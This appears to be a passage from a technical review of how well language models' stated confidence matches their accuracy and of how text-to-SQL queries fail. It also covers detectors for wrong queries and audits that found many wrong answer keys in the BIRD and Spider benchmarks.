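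Newer models do better on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* but are still poorly calibrated. The most accurate model on the leaderboard now gets 54.8% right, with a calibration error of 39%. Calibration errors across the leaderboard range from 20% to 89%. Two models that each get about 46.5% right have errors of 20% and 51%, so calibration can differ greatly between models with nearly the same accuracy on the same questions.

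The way the exam's questions were selected also exaggerates overconfidence. Exact-answer questions were considered only if several leading models got them wrong, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did no better than chance. This removes questions that models get right but keeps those on which they are confidently wrong. The questions in WikiTableQuestions are much older and were not chosen to be difficult for current models. Comparing the ECE on WikiTableQuestions with the exam's calibration error would therefore make answers about tables look easy to judge, which is as misleading as the opposite claim.

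Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, took a different approach and measured whether models decline to answer when they don't know. Their benchmark began with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Correct answers raise a model's score, wrong answers lower it and refusals carry no penalty, on a scale from −100 to 100. The benchmark's hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

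Correct answers don't enter this formula. Suppose two models each get ten of 100 questions wrong. The first answers the other 90 correctly, and its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declined. The second answers 40 correctly and declines 50, so its rate is 17%.

In the current results for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best overall score, at 54. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the leading models scored only slightly above 0. Version 1.1 omits questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the rise in the top score probably understates the improvement.

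These results show that some models now decline most questions they can't answer from memory, but not how well the models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. The hallucination rate is based on wrong answers and refusals rather than probabilities, so a rate of 4% isn't comparable with an ECE of 0.04 or with Voss's results on tables.

### The case for a real difference

Comparing tests on which the same model had similar accuracy removes some of the effect of difficulty. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 allow a rough comparison of this kind:

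| Model | Test | Material | Accuracy, % | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Law school logic puzzles | Text | 36.1 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA from memory | Text | 35.1 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o | TableBench | Tables | 36.1 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Law school logic puzzles | Text | 34.9 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | TableBench | Tables | 31.6 | 0.607 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA with options | Text | 73.4 | 0.037 |
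| GPT-4o | WikiTableQuestions | Tables | 76.2 | 0.234 |

In each comparison, the ECE is 0.09 to 0.29 higher on tables. These comparisons are better evidence for a real difference than Voss's ratio because they hold the model constant and accuracy roughly constant.

However, the prompts differed in ways that affect confidence. For the logic puzzles, Michael and colleagues asked for reasoning and then a probability for each of the five options, adding up to one. Voss asked for the answer and then a single score. Considering alternatives can greatly reduce overconfidence. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses with probabilities, its ECE on law questions was 0.167, compared with 0.397 when it reasoned step by step and gave one answer. That difference is larger than most of the differences between tables and text in the comparison above.

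The samples and the type of question also differ. The logic puzzles contributed only 86 questions, so chance could explain GPT-4o's difference between 0.50 and 0.594, though not DeepSeek-V3's much larger one. In the last comparison, only one of the tests offers options, four per question. Chhikara also found that, without options, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.53 for questions with numeric answers but 0.35 for questions about places. Questions about tables often ask for numbers, which could account for some of the apparent effect of tables.

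Another argument for a real difference is that tables give rise to particular kinds of error. Voss lists five:

- choosing the wrong column, for example when several could mean "revenue"
- confusing operations such as a sum and a count
- mistakes in rounding, units or financial notation
- answers that change with the format of the table
- missing values that lead to systematic errors without any warning

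These errors explain why a model might be wrong, but they increase overconfidence at a given accuracy only if the model's confidence doesn't fall when it makes them. This is plausible because a model that treats a blank cell as zero, for example, still gets an ordinary-looking average. When a model answers from memory, an unfamiliar name may be a clue that it doesn't know the answer. A table gives the model all the names and values it needs, so it may have no such clue when it skips a row.

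But most of the errors on the list can also occur with prose. A sentence can leave the meaning of "revenue" unclear, and a word problem can require a change of units. Models also struggle to add up many values given in sentences. The fourth kind of error has a counterpart in text, because a question can be reworded. Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in different words, and agreement between the answers had an average AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.564 for the model's stated confidence after reasoning step by step. Voss's list is therefore a reason to test whether overconfidence is worse on tables, but it does not show that it is.

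### A fair test

No published study appears to have compared models' stated confidence on tables and on text while keeping the models, prompts and facts the same and matching accuracy. Earlier experiments presented the same facts in both formats and measured accuracy, which was similar or slightly better with tables. Repeating those experiments and also asking the models how confident they are would provide much of the missing evidence.

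A program could invent the facts, such as the orders of fictional shops, so that no model could know them from training. It would write each set of facts once as a table and once as sentences, and calculate the correct answers. Every model would answer every question in both forms, in separate conversations. The instructions, the grading, the randomness of the sampling and whether the model gives its answer or its confidence first would stay the same. Each model would be able to run code in both conditions or in neither.

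The questions should range from single lookups to sums over hundreds of values, so that each form produces both high and low accuracy. Let $C_T$ and $A_T$ be average confidence and accuracy with tables, and $C_P$ and $A_P$ the same with prose. The effect of tables on the overconfidence gap is

$$\Delta = (C_T - A_T) - (C_P - A_P) = (C_T - C_P) - (A_T - A_P).$$

When accuracy is the same in both forms, $A_T - A_P$ is zero, so the effect is simply the difference in confidence.

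Suppose a model gets 80% right when it reads ten orders in sentences and 60% right when it reads 200 orders in a table, with 90% confidence in both cases. It is overconfident by 10 points on the prose and 30 on the table. To separate the effect of format from difficulty, researchers can adjust the number of orders until accuracy is 70% in both forms. If confidence is still 90% in both, the model is overconfident by 20 points in each, and the original difference came entirely from difficulty. If confidence is 90% for prose but 97% for the table, the table adds 7 points of overconfidence.

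The researchers would have to match accuracy on tables and text by choosing levels of difficulty, not by picking individual questions after seeing the answers. For example, keeping only the questions a model got right in both forms would make accuracy 100% and hide any overconfidence. They should also choose the levels with one set of questions and measure the gap with another. Otherwise, accuracy might match partly by luck and differ on new questions.

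The test would need many questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the gap at the usual 5% significance level, with accuracy at 70%, it would take about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,\sqrt{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}300$$

questions per model. This estimate ignores variation in confidence and assumes that being right in one form tells us nothing about being right in the other. In practice, a model would often get the same question right or wrong in both forms, which would reduce the number needed.

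The researchers should test both chat models and reasoning models, since their confidence responds so differently to difficulty. They should also report AUROC for each form, because two forms with the same overconfidence gap could still differ in how well low confidence predicts wrong answers.

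## How generated SQL goes wrong

A database engine raises an error when it can't run a query, but it doesn't check whether a query that runs answers the question. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes hallucinations in SQL as easy to detect because the engine reports them. However, in *A Study of In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 4,602 generated queries that had failed the tests of Spider and BIRD. About four in five of the errors they could classify let the query run and return a wrong result.

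### Three faulty queries

The shop's total sales are 150. A model asked for this figure might guess the name of the column:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders;
```

The user sees an error such as "no such column: amount" and no figure.

Many systems hide the database's error message from the user and send it back to the model with a request for a new query. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, methods that used the engine's feedback repaired 52 to 70% of the errors in syntax and in table or column names, compared with about 38% for methods that did not. But a failed repair can also turn a simple error into one that is harder to detect, so that the user gets a wrong figure instead of an error message.

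A query that uses an invented column can run without an error. If the model puts the name in double quotation marks, as in `SUM("amount")`, SQLite can read it as text. `SUM` counts that text as zero, so a query for total sales returns 0.

The second query is a silent failure, because it joins the two tables before summing:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN order_items AS i ON o.order_id = i.order_id;
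```

The join produces these rows:

| order_id | total | item_id |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 3 |

The query adds up the middle column, so the user sees 250, with nothing to suggest that it is 100 too high. A hasty fix may introduce an error that is just as hard to notice. For example, `SUM(DISTINCT o.total)` returns the correct 150 on this data, but it would be wrong if two orders had the same total.

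For the third query, someone asks for the total of order #1, and the model copies the number sign:

```sql
SELECT total FROM orders WHERE order_id = '#1';
```

The table stores the order number as 1, so in SQLite no row matches. The user sees a blank table or a note that there are no results, and may conclude that the order does not exist. If the user asked how many items order #1 contains, the same filter with `COUNT(*)` would return 0, which looks like a normal answer even though the correct one is 2.

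### Schema-based and logic-based hallucinations

Qu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Before Generation, Align it!*, divide hallucinations in SQL into two classes. Schema-based hallucinations concern the elements of the database: the model uses the wrong tables or columns, invents them, or misstates a value. Logic-based hallucinations concern what the query does with those elements, such as how it joins, groups or calculates. Each class has three types:

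| Class | Type | Share, % | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema-based | Schema contradiction | 30 | Taking a column from a table that does not have it |
| Schema-based | Attribute overanalysis | 49 | Returning a player's height when the question asks only for the name |
| Schema-based | Value misrepresentation | 24 | Searching for "M" when the database stores "Male" |
| Logic-based | Join redundancy | 15 | Joining a table that the question does not need |
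| Logic-based | Clause abuse | 25 | Adding a grouping that changes the order or number of results |
| Logic-based | Mathematical delusion | 17 | Calling a function `DIVIDE(a, b)` that does not exist |

The shares add up to 160%, so one query can contain several types. In the shop's case, the invented column is a schema contradiction, the extra join is a join redundancy and the filter on "#1" is a value misrepresentation.

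The class of a hallucination does not determine whether the user sees an error. The invented column and the wrong value are both schema-based, but only the invented column causes an error. The invented `DIVIDE` function is logic-based and also causes an error.

Qu and colleagues also point out that a hallucination does not always make the result wrong. If each of the shop's orders had exactly one item, the unnecessary join would still return the right total. *OpenSearch-SQL* (2025) uses the word even more broadly, to include differences between runs that come only from random sampling. A hallucination rate for SQL can therefore be higher or lower than the share of wrong answers.

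### How often each error occurs

Shen and colleagues tested four text-to-SQL systems, MAC-SQL, DIN-SQL, CHESS and DEA-SQL, which prompt a general language model in several steps. They ran all four with GPT-3.5 and two of them also with GPT-4o. The questions came from the development sets of Spider and BIRD, and all queries ran in SQLite. Of 12,340 generated queries, 4,602 returned a different result from the reference query.

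Three of the researchers independently labelled the first 2,460 of these in batches of 100, and discussed each batch until they agreed. They then applied the resulting categories to the rest and added new ones where necessary. The labels describe what would have to change to make the query correct. The analysis took about 840 hours of work and produced 29 error types in seven categories.

One of the seven categories is "not an error". For 1,905 queries, about 41% of those that had failed, the researchers considered the test result unreliable, in about half of these cases because the reference query was itself wrong. Others returned the right information in a different format. They left these queries out of the error statistics and counted 3,655 errors in the rest:

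| Category | What is wrong | Errors | Share, % | Does the query run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The query breaks the rules of SQL or calls a function that the engine lacks | 73 | 2.0 | No |
| Schema | The engine can't match a name to a table or column | 316 | 8.6 | Rarely |
| Logic | The query has a flaw that is visible without knowing the database or the question | 75 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Convention | The query conflicts with what the columns contain or how they relate | 485 | 13.3 | Yes |
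| Semantic | The query does not match the question | 1,129 | 30.9 | Yes |
| Others | The query needs a complete rewrite, or the error is very rare | 1,577 | 43.1 | Not stated |

Models rarely invent tables, columns or functions. Only 67 errors involved a table or column name that appears nowhere in the database, and another 27 involved an invented function. More often, the query referred to an existing column in the wrong table, which happened 176 times.

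The most common specific error was returning the wrong information, which happened 421 times. For example, one question asked whose post was the most popular, and the query returned the number of views. The second most common, with 339 errors, was filtering on a value that the column can't contain, such as "legal" in a column that stores "Legal". Wrong tables accounted for 276 errors and wrong conditions for 236. A model can also misread a question because the database doesn't define a term the question uses.

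Some of the less common errors are especially hard to notice. SQLite drops the decimals when it divides one whole number by another, so one query returned 1 when the correct ratio was 1.416. In another case, the database stored lap speeds as text, so the engine ranked 91.610 above 257.320. It compares text character by character, and 9 comes after 2.

The syntax and schema categories contain 389 errors, or 10.6% of the total, but this probably understates how often queries fail visibly. The labels do not break down the errors in queries that need a complete rewrite, and some of those queries may not run either. MapleDoctor, a program Shen and colleagues built to check queries for signs of errors, found 877 syntax and schema errors among 3,771 wrong queries. Even if each of these errors had stopped a different query, roughly three quarters of the wrong queries would still have run.

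Visible errors also become rarer as models improve. When MAC-SQL switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o on BIRD, its syntax and schema errors fell 82%, from 96 to 17, while all its other errors fell only 38%, from 690 to 431. GPT-4o therefore made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them were silent. Both models are now old, so this change is more informative than the exact shares.

CodeS, a model trained specifically to write SQL, had an even higher share of silent failures. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that only 9 of the model's 667 errors on BIRD and 2 of its 170 errors on Spider broke the rules of SQL or referred to something invalid. The others gave no error message.

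### Detecting wrong queries that run

Simple rules can find some silent failures. For example, MapleDoctor checks whether a filter uses a value that the column can't contain, or whether a join compares two columns with no values in common. Together with its checks for queries that don't run, these rules identified 1,416 of the 3,771 wrong queries, or 38%, and raised 265 false alarms.

An empty result is a useful warning of a query error on some databases but not on others. MapleDoctor's check for empty results found 232 real errors with no false alarms on BIRD, but 51 real errors with 88 false alarms on Spider. An empty result can be the right answer, so a system that treats every one as a mistake may replace a correct query with a wrong one.

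A person or a model has to compare the query with the question to find the remaining errors. Liu and colleagues built NL2SQL-BUGs to test how well language models do this. They first removed BIRD questions that were ambiguous or had wrong reference queries. Three text-to-SQL systems then wrote queries for the rest, and the benchmark contains 1,019 of these queries that were correct and 999 that ran but were wrong. Two doctoral students labelled each error with one or more of 31 types, and a third expert helped settle disagreements.

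Six models received a question, the schema and a query, and judged whether the query was correct:

| Model | Accuracy, % | Wrong queries caught, % | Right queries accepted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.8 | 85.3 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.8 | 67.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4 | 86.2 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.4 | 86.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 | 82.3 | 61.0 |

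The six models had an average accuracy of 75.2% at telling right SQL queries from wrong ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. Five of them caught most of the wrong queries but also rejected about a third or more of the right ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted most of the right queries but also accepted many of the wrong ones.

False alarms matter more in normal use, where most queries are right. Suppose a system writes 100 queries and 80 are right. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would flag 17 of the 20 wrong queries and 25 of the 80 right ones, so only about 40% of its warnings would be justified. It would judge 72 of the 100 queries correctly, compared with 80 if it had accepted them all.

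The models were even worse at identifying the type of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 71% of the queries that left out a condition stated in the question. None of the six models ever identified a wrong type of join, such as one that drops students who have taken no courses. The best model identified 7% of the errors in the use of `DISTINCT`, the keyword that removes duplicates.

The benchmark's labels can miss queries that give the right result only by luck on the current data. Liu and colleagues define such queries as wrong, but they labelled queries by comparing results on that data, so a query like the shop's `SUM(DISTINCT o.total)` would count as right.

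*Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SQLHD, a method that looks for contradictions between a model's answers. It changes the question in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, adding "Tell me" to the start of a question should not change the result, but asking for the shop's smallest order instead of its largest should. SQLHD first applies eight such rules to the tables and columns that the model picks for each version of the question. If it finds no contradiction, it applies nine more to the results of the finished queries. It needs no reference query, but it makes about twelve calls to the model per question.

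Yang and colleagues tested SQLHD on altered versions of Spider and BIRD with several models, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. It caught 82 to 98% of hallucinations (recall), but 28 to 45% of its warnings were false alarms (a precision of 55 to 72%). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 69.4% to 82.8%.

These figures can't mean that SQLHD catches 82 to 98% of all wrong queries. If $h$ is the share of cases that count as hallucinations, $r$ the recall and $p$ the precision, then the detector's errors consist of missed hallucinations and false alarms:

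$$1-\text{accuracy} = h\left[(1-r) + r\,\frac{1-p}{p}\right].$$

For GPT-3.5 on the two altered versions of BIRD, the reported accuracies of 97.2% and 92.2% imply that only about 6% and 11% of cases counted as hallucinations. But Qu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 got 63% of BIRD's development questions wrong. It seems that either most wrong queries don't count as hallucinations under SQLHD's test, or the test counts something other than whole queries.

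Like self-consistency, SQLHD misses mistakes that a model makes every time. In *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also compare results across rewritten questions, but decide by majority vote. They report higher precision and recall than earlier detectors. Both methods give a verdict on each query, whereas a confidence score can rank queries by how likely they are to be right.

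### Errors that start in simpler questions

All these studies examine finished queries. In *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026) tested whether the same errors already appear in simpler versions of a question. They used a program to split the reference queries for 500 BIRD questions into 1,384 queries of increasing complexity, each of which runs on its own. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a matching question for each query. In the shop example, the first query might return total sales and the last might return total sales from orders above 60.

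Five models, from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a query for every step, and fixed rules labelled the results with the six error types from Qu and colleagues. An error type is recurrent if it appears in an earlier step and again in the final query, and emergent if it appears only in the final query.

Schema contradictions, such as unsupported table or column names, were common. A model that made one in a simple step was relatively likely to make another in the final query. Clause abuse, such as an extra `GROUP BY` or `LIMIT`, recurred less than several other types of error and was more likely to appear for the first time in the final query. Moore and colleagues suggest that the final query may offer more opportunities to add clauses, but they did not test this.

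Most final errors can be new even when the recurrence rate is high. Suppose an error type appears early for 10 of 100 questions, and the final queries for 8 of those 10 still contain it. It also appears in the final queries for 18 of the other 90 questions. The recurrence rate is then 80% and the emergence rate 20%, but 18 of the 26 final errors are new.

In the basic version of the experiment, the models did not see their earlier answers, so an early mistake could not cause a later one. When a second version showed them the previous questions and queries, recurrence became more likely and emergence less likely for most combinations of model and error type. Average execution accuracy barely changed, from 38.3% to 37.6%. Earlier steps may give a model useful context but may also lead it to repeat its mistakes.

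The labels are a weak point of this study, because several of the rules treat differences from the reference query as hallucinations. For the shop's largest order, the reference query might be:

```sql
SELECT order_id FROM orders
WHERE total = (SELECT MAX(total) FROM orders);
```

A model might write this instead:

```sql
SELECT order_id FROM orders
ORDER BY total DESC LIMIT 1;
```

Both return order 1, but the rules would label the second query as clause abuse because the reference has no `ORDER BY` or `LIMIT`. Other rules flag any additional join or column, even if the result is the same. Complex questions usually allow more ways to write a correct query, so some of the clause abuse that appears only at the end may be harmless variation. Moore and colleagues did not check the labels comprehensively against human judgments, and they call them indicators rather than definitive findings of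 error.

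## Wrong answer keys in the SQL benchmarks

A correct query can fail on execution accuracy if the reference query is wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 263 of the 498 distinct questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official sample of BIRD's development questions. They also found errors in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (62.8%).

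### An audit in three stages

In the first stage, an automated reviewer called SAR-Agent, running on OpenAI's o3, examined each item. It wrote small queries to test parts of the reference query, ran them on the database and produced a report. It flagged 274 items in Mini-Dev and 79 in Spider 2.0-Snow.

In the second stage, two researchers independently checked the reasons for each flag, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. They confirmed 228 flags in Mini-Dev and 70 in Spider 2.0-Snow. In the third stage, they searched the same databases for more cases of the mistakes they had found. For Mini-Dev, they also added errors from an earlier list by the company Arcwise.

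An item has three parts: the question, the reference query and often a hint that explains a term or gives a formula. Jin and Zhu sort the errors into four kinds, and one item can have several:

| Kind of error | Mini-Dev items | Spider 2.0-Snow items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question's wording | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the limits of a range, but the query includes them |
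| The query misuses the data or the schema | 152 | 44 | An event has several budget rows, and the query does not add them up |
| The query or hint relies on wrong domain knowledge | 28 | 9 | A hint equates "K-12" with grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables |

One Spider 2.0-Snow question asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The reference query uses `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, but Snowflake takes the longitude first, so the query searches north-western Ukraine instead. A model that puts the coordinates in the right order is marked wrong. Four other reference queries produce duplicate rows and don't remove them.

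The headline rates count ambiguous questions as errors, so they do not mean that more than half of the reference queries are wrong. Without the items marked as ambiguous, the rates would be 37% for Mini-Dev and 48% for Spider 2.0-Snow.

Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, report that 132 reference queries (26.5%) were changed in a version of Mini-Dev with corrected questions and hints. Another corrected version keeps the original questions and hints, and only 80 of its reference queries (16.1%) needed a change. The second figure is the better estimate of how often the answer key is wrong for the question as written.

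All these figures could be too low, since nobody checked every unflagged item by hand. SAR-Agent found 138 of the 161 faulty items on Arcwise's list, but an o3-based reviewer that Zhu and Choi used on BIRD's training questions caught only 24.5% of the errors that experts eventually found.

### Sixteen systems before and after correction

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that had errors. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 hints. For six items, they also added rows to the data because a wrong query could otherwise have passed. For example, one question was about the slowest lap in a race, but the database stores lap times as text. They added a lap of more than 11 minutes, which a query that sorts the times as text would rank incorrectly.

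They then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. Twelve systems scored higher after the correction and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to 31%. The ranking changed considerably:

| System | Relative change in accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | +30.6% | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| GenaSQL | +26.6% | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | +29.3% | 14 | 5 |
| GSR | +3% | 4 | 13 |
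| Contextual-SQL | Lower | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | Lower | 2 | 11 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, partly because some of its queries had been correct but were marked wrong under the old key. On 12 of the questions it newly got right, the researchers had changed only the reference query, and CHESS's original query already matched the corrected one on 11 of them. In five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten `DISTINCT` inside a count. On another 14 questions, the researchers had also changed the question or the hint, so those gains may only show that CHESS does better when the question is clear.

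CodeS's score fell the most in relative terms, from 56% to 52%. On two questions, it had left out the same `DISTINCT` as the annotators, so its wrong answers had matched the old key.

With only 100 questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so some systems could change places by chance. But the choice of questions can't easily explain the change in ranking. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample.

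The corrected key may still favour language models. The researchers revised each item up to three times to reach agreement with SAR-Agent, so where several answers are defensible, the key may lean towards the one o3 tends to give.

### Why better models seem to fail on wrong labels

Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, built methods that check a query without a reference query and used them to audit three benchmarks, Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA. Over two thirds of the apparent failures came from flawed labels, not from the system that wrote the SQL.

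That share is much higher than the share of wrong labels in a benchmark, because a good system makes few mistakes of its own. Let $A$ be the system's true accuracy and $e$ the share of questions with a wrong key. If no answer to those questions matches the key, the measured accuracy is

$$A' = (1-e)\,A.$$

The measured failures, $1-A'$, include a share $eA$ of all answers that are actually right. If 16.1% of the keys are wrong, as in the narrower count for Mini-Dev, the results are:

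| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of measured failures that are right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 19% |
| 85% | 71% | 48% |
| 95% | 80% | 75% |

A wrong key therefore distorts a strong system's score more than a weak one's and makes the difference between them look smaller. The calculation slightly exaggerates this effect, since some answers will match a wrong key, as CodeS's did.

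Even a correct reference query can cause valid answers to be marked wrong. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that a request for "a list of customers" might call for names, customer numbers or both. Most evaluation programs, however, accept only one reference query. The programs also differ in how they treat row order and extra columns, so the same query can pass in one evaluation and fail in another.

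### Wrong queries that match by chance

Execution accuracy can also be too high, because a wrong query can match the reference result by luck, especially if the database contains no unusual cases. In *ParSEval*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) give the example of two queries that count the schools in a county. One uses `COUNT(School)`, which counts school names, and the other uses `COUNT(CDSCode)`, which counts identification codes. They return the same number unless a row has a code but no name. In a table with three codes and two names, `COUNT(School)` returns 2 and `COUNT(CDSCode)` returns 3.

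A program can find such differences by searching for a small database on which the two queries return different results. *SpotIt* (2025) applied this search to ten systems from the BIRD leaderboard, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 to 14.2%.

Zhu and Choi found a higher rate while training a model to write SQL. Among queries whose results matched the reference query's, a checking program called VeriEQL showed that 28.8 to 38.4% were not equivalent to the reference. The average was 32.8%, and it didn't fall as the model improved. One query was supposed to find a customer's average order value but averaged the prices of individual items. Its answer was right only because each of that customer's orders contained a single item.

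These rates may overstate how often a wrong query passes. The search only shows that two queries can return different results on some database, which may contain combinations of values that never occur in practice. It also treats the reference query as correct, so if the error is in the reference, the mismatch is counted against the other query.

### Human-level accuracy on verified data

Wrong keys do more damage when developers use them for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several queries for each training question, and a program rewards those that return the reference result. If the reference query omits `DISTINCT`, the program rewards queries that omit it too. Zhu and Choi gave 30 problems that need `DISTINCT` to a model trained on BIRD's original questions, and it used the keyword correctly in only five.

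ReViSQL trains a model on about 2,500 questions from BIRD's training set that experts corrected in two to four rounds each. The experts found at least one part wrong in 61% of the items and corrected 52% of the reference queries. In the version for BIRD, a query that returns the right result earns only 80% of the reward if VeriEQL shows that it is not equivalent to the reference. The model also loses part of the reward if it doesn't turn each hint into a condition and check the finished query against it.

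The researchers applied the method to Kimi-K2.6, an open model, and tested it on the two corrected versions of Mini-Dev:

| What the test version corrects | Accuracy with one answer, % | With a vote over 16 answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, hints and reference queries | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Reference queries only | 91.4 | 93.0 |

Three of the four results match or exceed the human score on BIRD, which is 92.96%. But people earned that score on BIRD's original test set, not on these questions, and nobody knows how they would do with the corrected key. The same research group cleaned both the training and the test questions, so the model may have learned the group's conventions, such as how to treat ties and missing values, as well as better SQL.

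Correcting the training data had a large effect. On the two test versions, training on the cleaned set alone raised the model's accuracy by 5.0 and 7.2 points, while training on BIRD's original set, which is almost four times as large, lowered it by 5.0 and 7.0 points. With another model, Qwen3-235B, the cleaned data gave accuracies 12 and 14 points higher than the original data on two versions of Spider 2.0, whose questions the group had not corrected for the test. This suggests that the effect is not just a matter of conventions.

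Zhu and Choi then examined the 64 failures that remained in the vote over 16 answers. They attributed 44 (69%) to ambiguous questions and 20 (31%) to the model:

| Source | Problem | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Form of the output | 20 | A ratio could be a fraction or a percentage |
| Question | Scope of a condition or total | 15 | "Single-bonded molecules" could have only single bonds, or at least one |
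| Question | Choice of column or value | 9 | "Fresno schools" could be in the city or the county |
| Model | Misuse of the schema or values | 12 | The query includes rows that do not describe schools |
| Model | Other errors in logic or output | 5 | A join drops valid rows |
| Model | Ignored hint | 3 | The query uses a different column from the one in the hint |

The two test versions contain the same items, so the 64 failures involve only 43 distinct problems. On each version, the researchers attributed ten failures to the model, or 2% of the 498 questions. But they were judging their own model, and another team might count some of its interpretations as mistakes. Ambiguity accounts for 20 of the 30 failures on the version with corrected questions, so the corrections did not eliminate it.

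### Current leaderboards and revised keys

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* that the best score on BIRD's leaderboard was still about 82% in late August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s in the same paper, but on the version of Mini-Dev with corrected reference queries, so their scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's. Google's Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.04% on the original benchmark in June, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%.

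BIRD ranks systems on a hidden test set, which outsiders cannot audit. If 16.1% of its keys were also wrong, a perfect system would score only about 84% unless it sometimes matched a wrong key. Humans scored much higher on the same set, which suggests that its keys are more accurate than that, or that people often made the same choices as the annotators.

The makers of both benchmarks have revised their published answer keys several times. BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes a clean-up in September 2023 that raised GPT-4's score on the development set from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%. The BIRD team made major changes to Mini-Dev in July 2025. That November, BIRD (2025) released a new development set with revised questions, hints and reference queries, but noted that some ambiguity is inherent in the task.

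The Spider 2.0 team updated its reference queries in October 2025. Jin and Zhu used the first version of Mini-Dev and the Spider 2.0-Snow key from August 2025, so their error rates do not apply to the current keys. No published audit appears to have measured the error rates of the revised versions.

At the end of May 2026, the top three systems on Spider 2.0-Snow scored 90.31, 86.28 and 84.10. The audit makes the highest score hard to interpret. If 62.8% of all 547 items were still faulty, the leader would have had to match the answer key on about 85% of those to score 90.31. The update may have removed many errors, or the errors may often leave the result unchanged. Systems may also have learned to reproduce the key, since Lei and colleagues have published the expected answers so that developers can test their own systems.

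Some Spider 2.0 databases also change over time, so the same system can get a different score on a different day. Database engines can interpret the same SQL differently. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* argues that these problems keep the achievable score well below 100% and that very high scores need scrutiny.

### When justified confidence looks like overconfidence

Wrong answer keys distort calibration figures because they change the measured accuracy. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time and always gives its confidence as 85%, so it is perfectly calibrated. With 16.1% of the keys wrong, its measured accuracy is 71%, and it appears overconfident by 14 points. Recalibrating it on these keys would lower its confidence to 71% and make it underconfident.

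Wrong labels also make a confidence score look worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They put some right answers, which often have high confidence, into the group of wrong ones. If the label errors are unrelated to the model's confidence, the measured AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}' = (1-q)\,\mathrm{AUROC} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q, \qquad q = \frac{eA}{1-A'},$$

where $q$ is the share of measured failures that are actually right. For a model with a true accuracy of 85%, $q$ is 0.48, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.66. A useful warning signal could therefore seem weak because the benchmark counts many of the model's right answers as failures.

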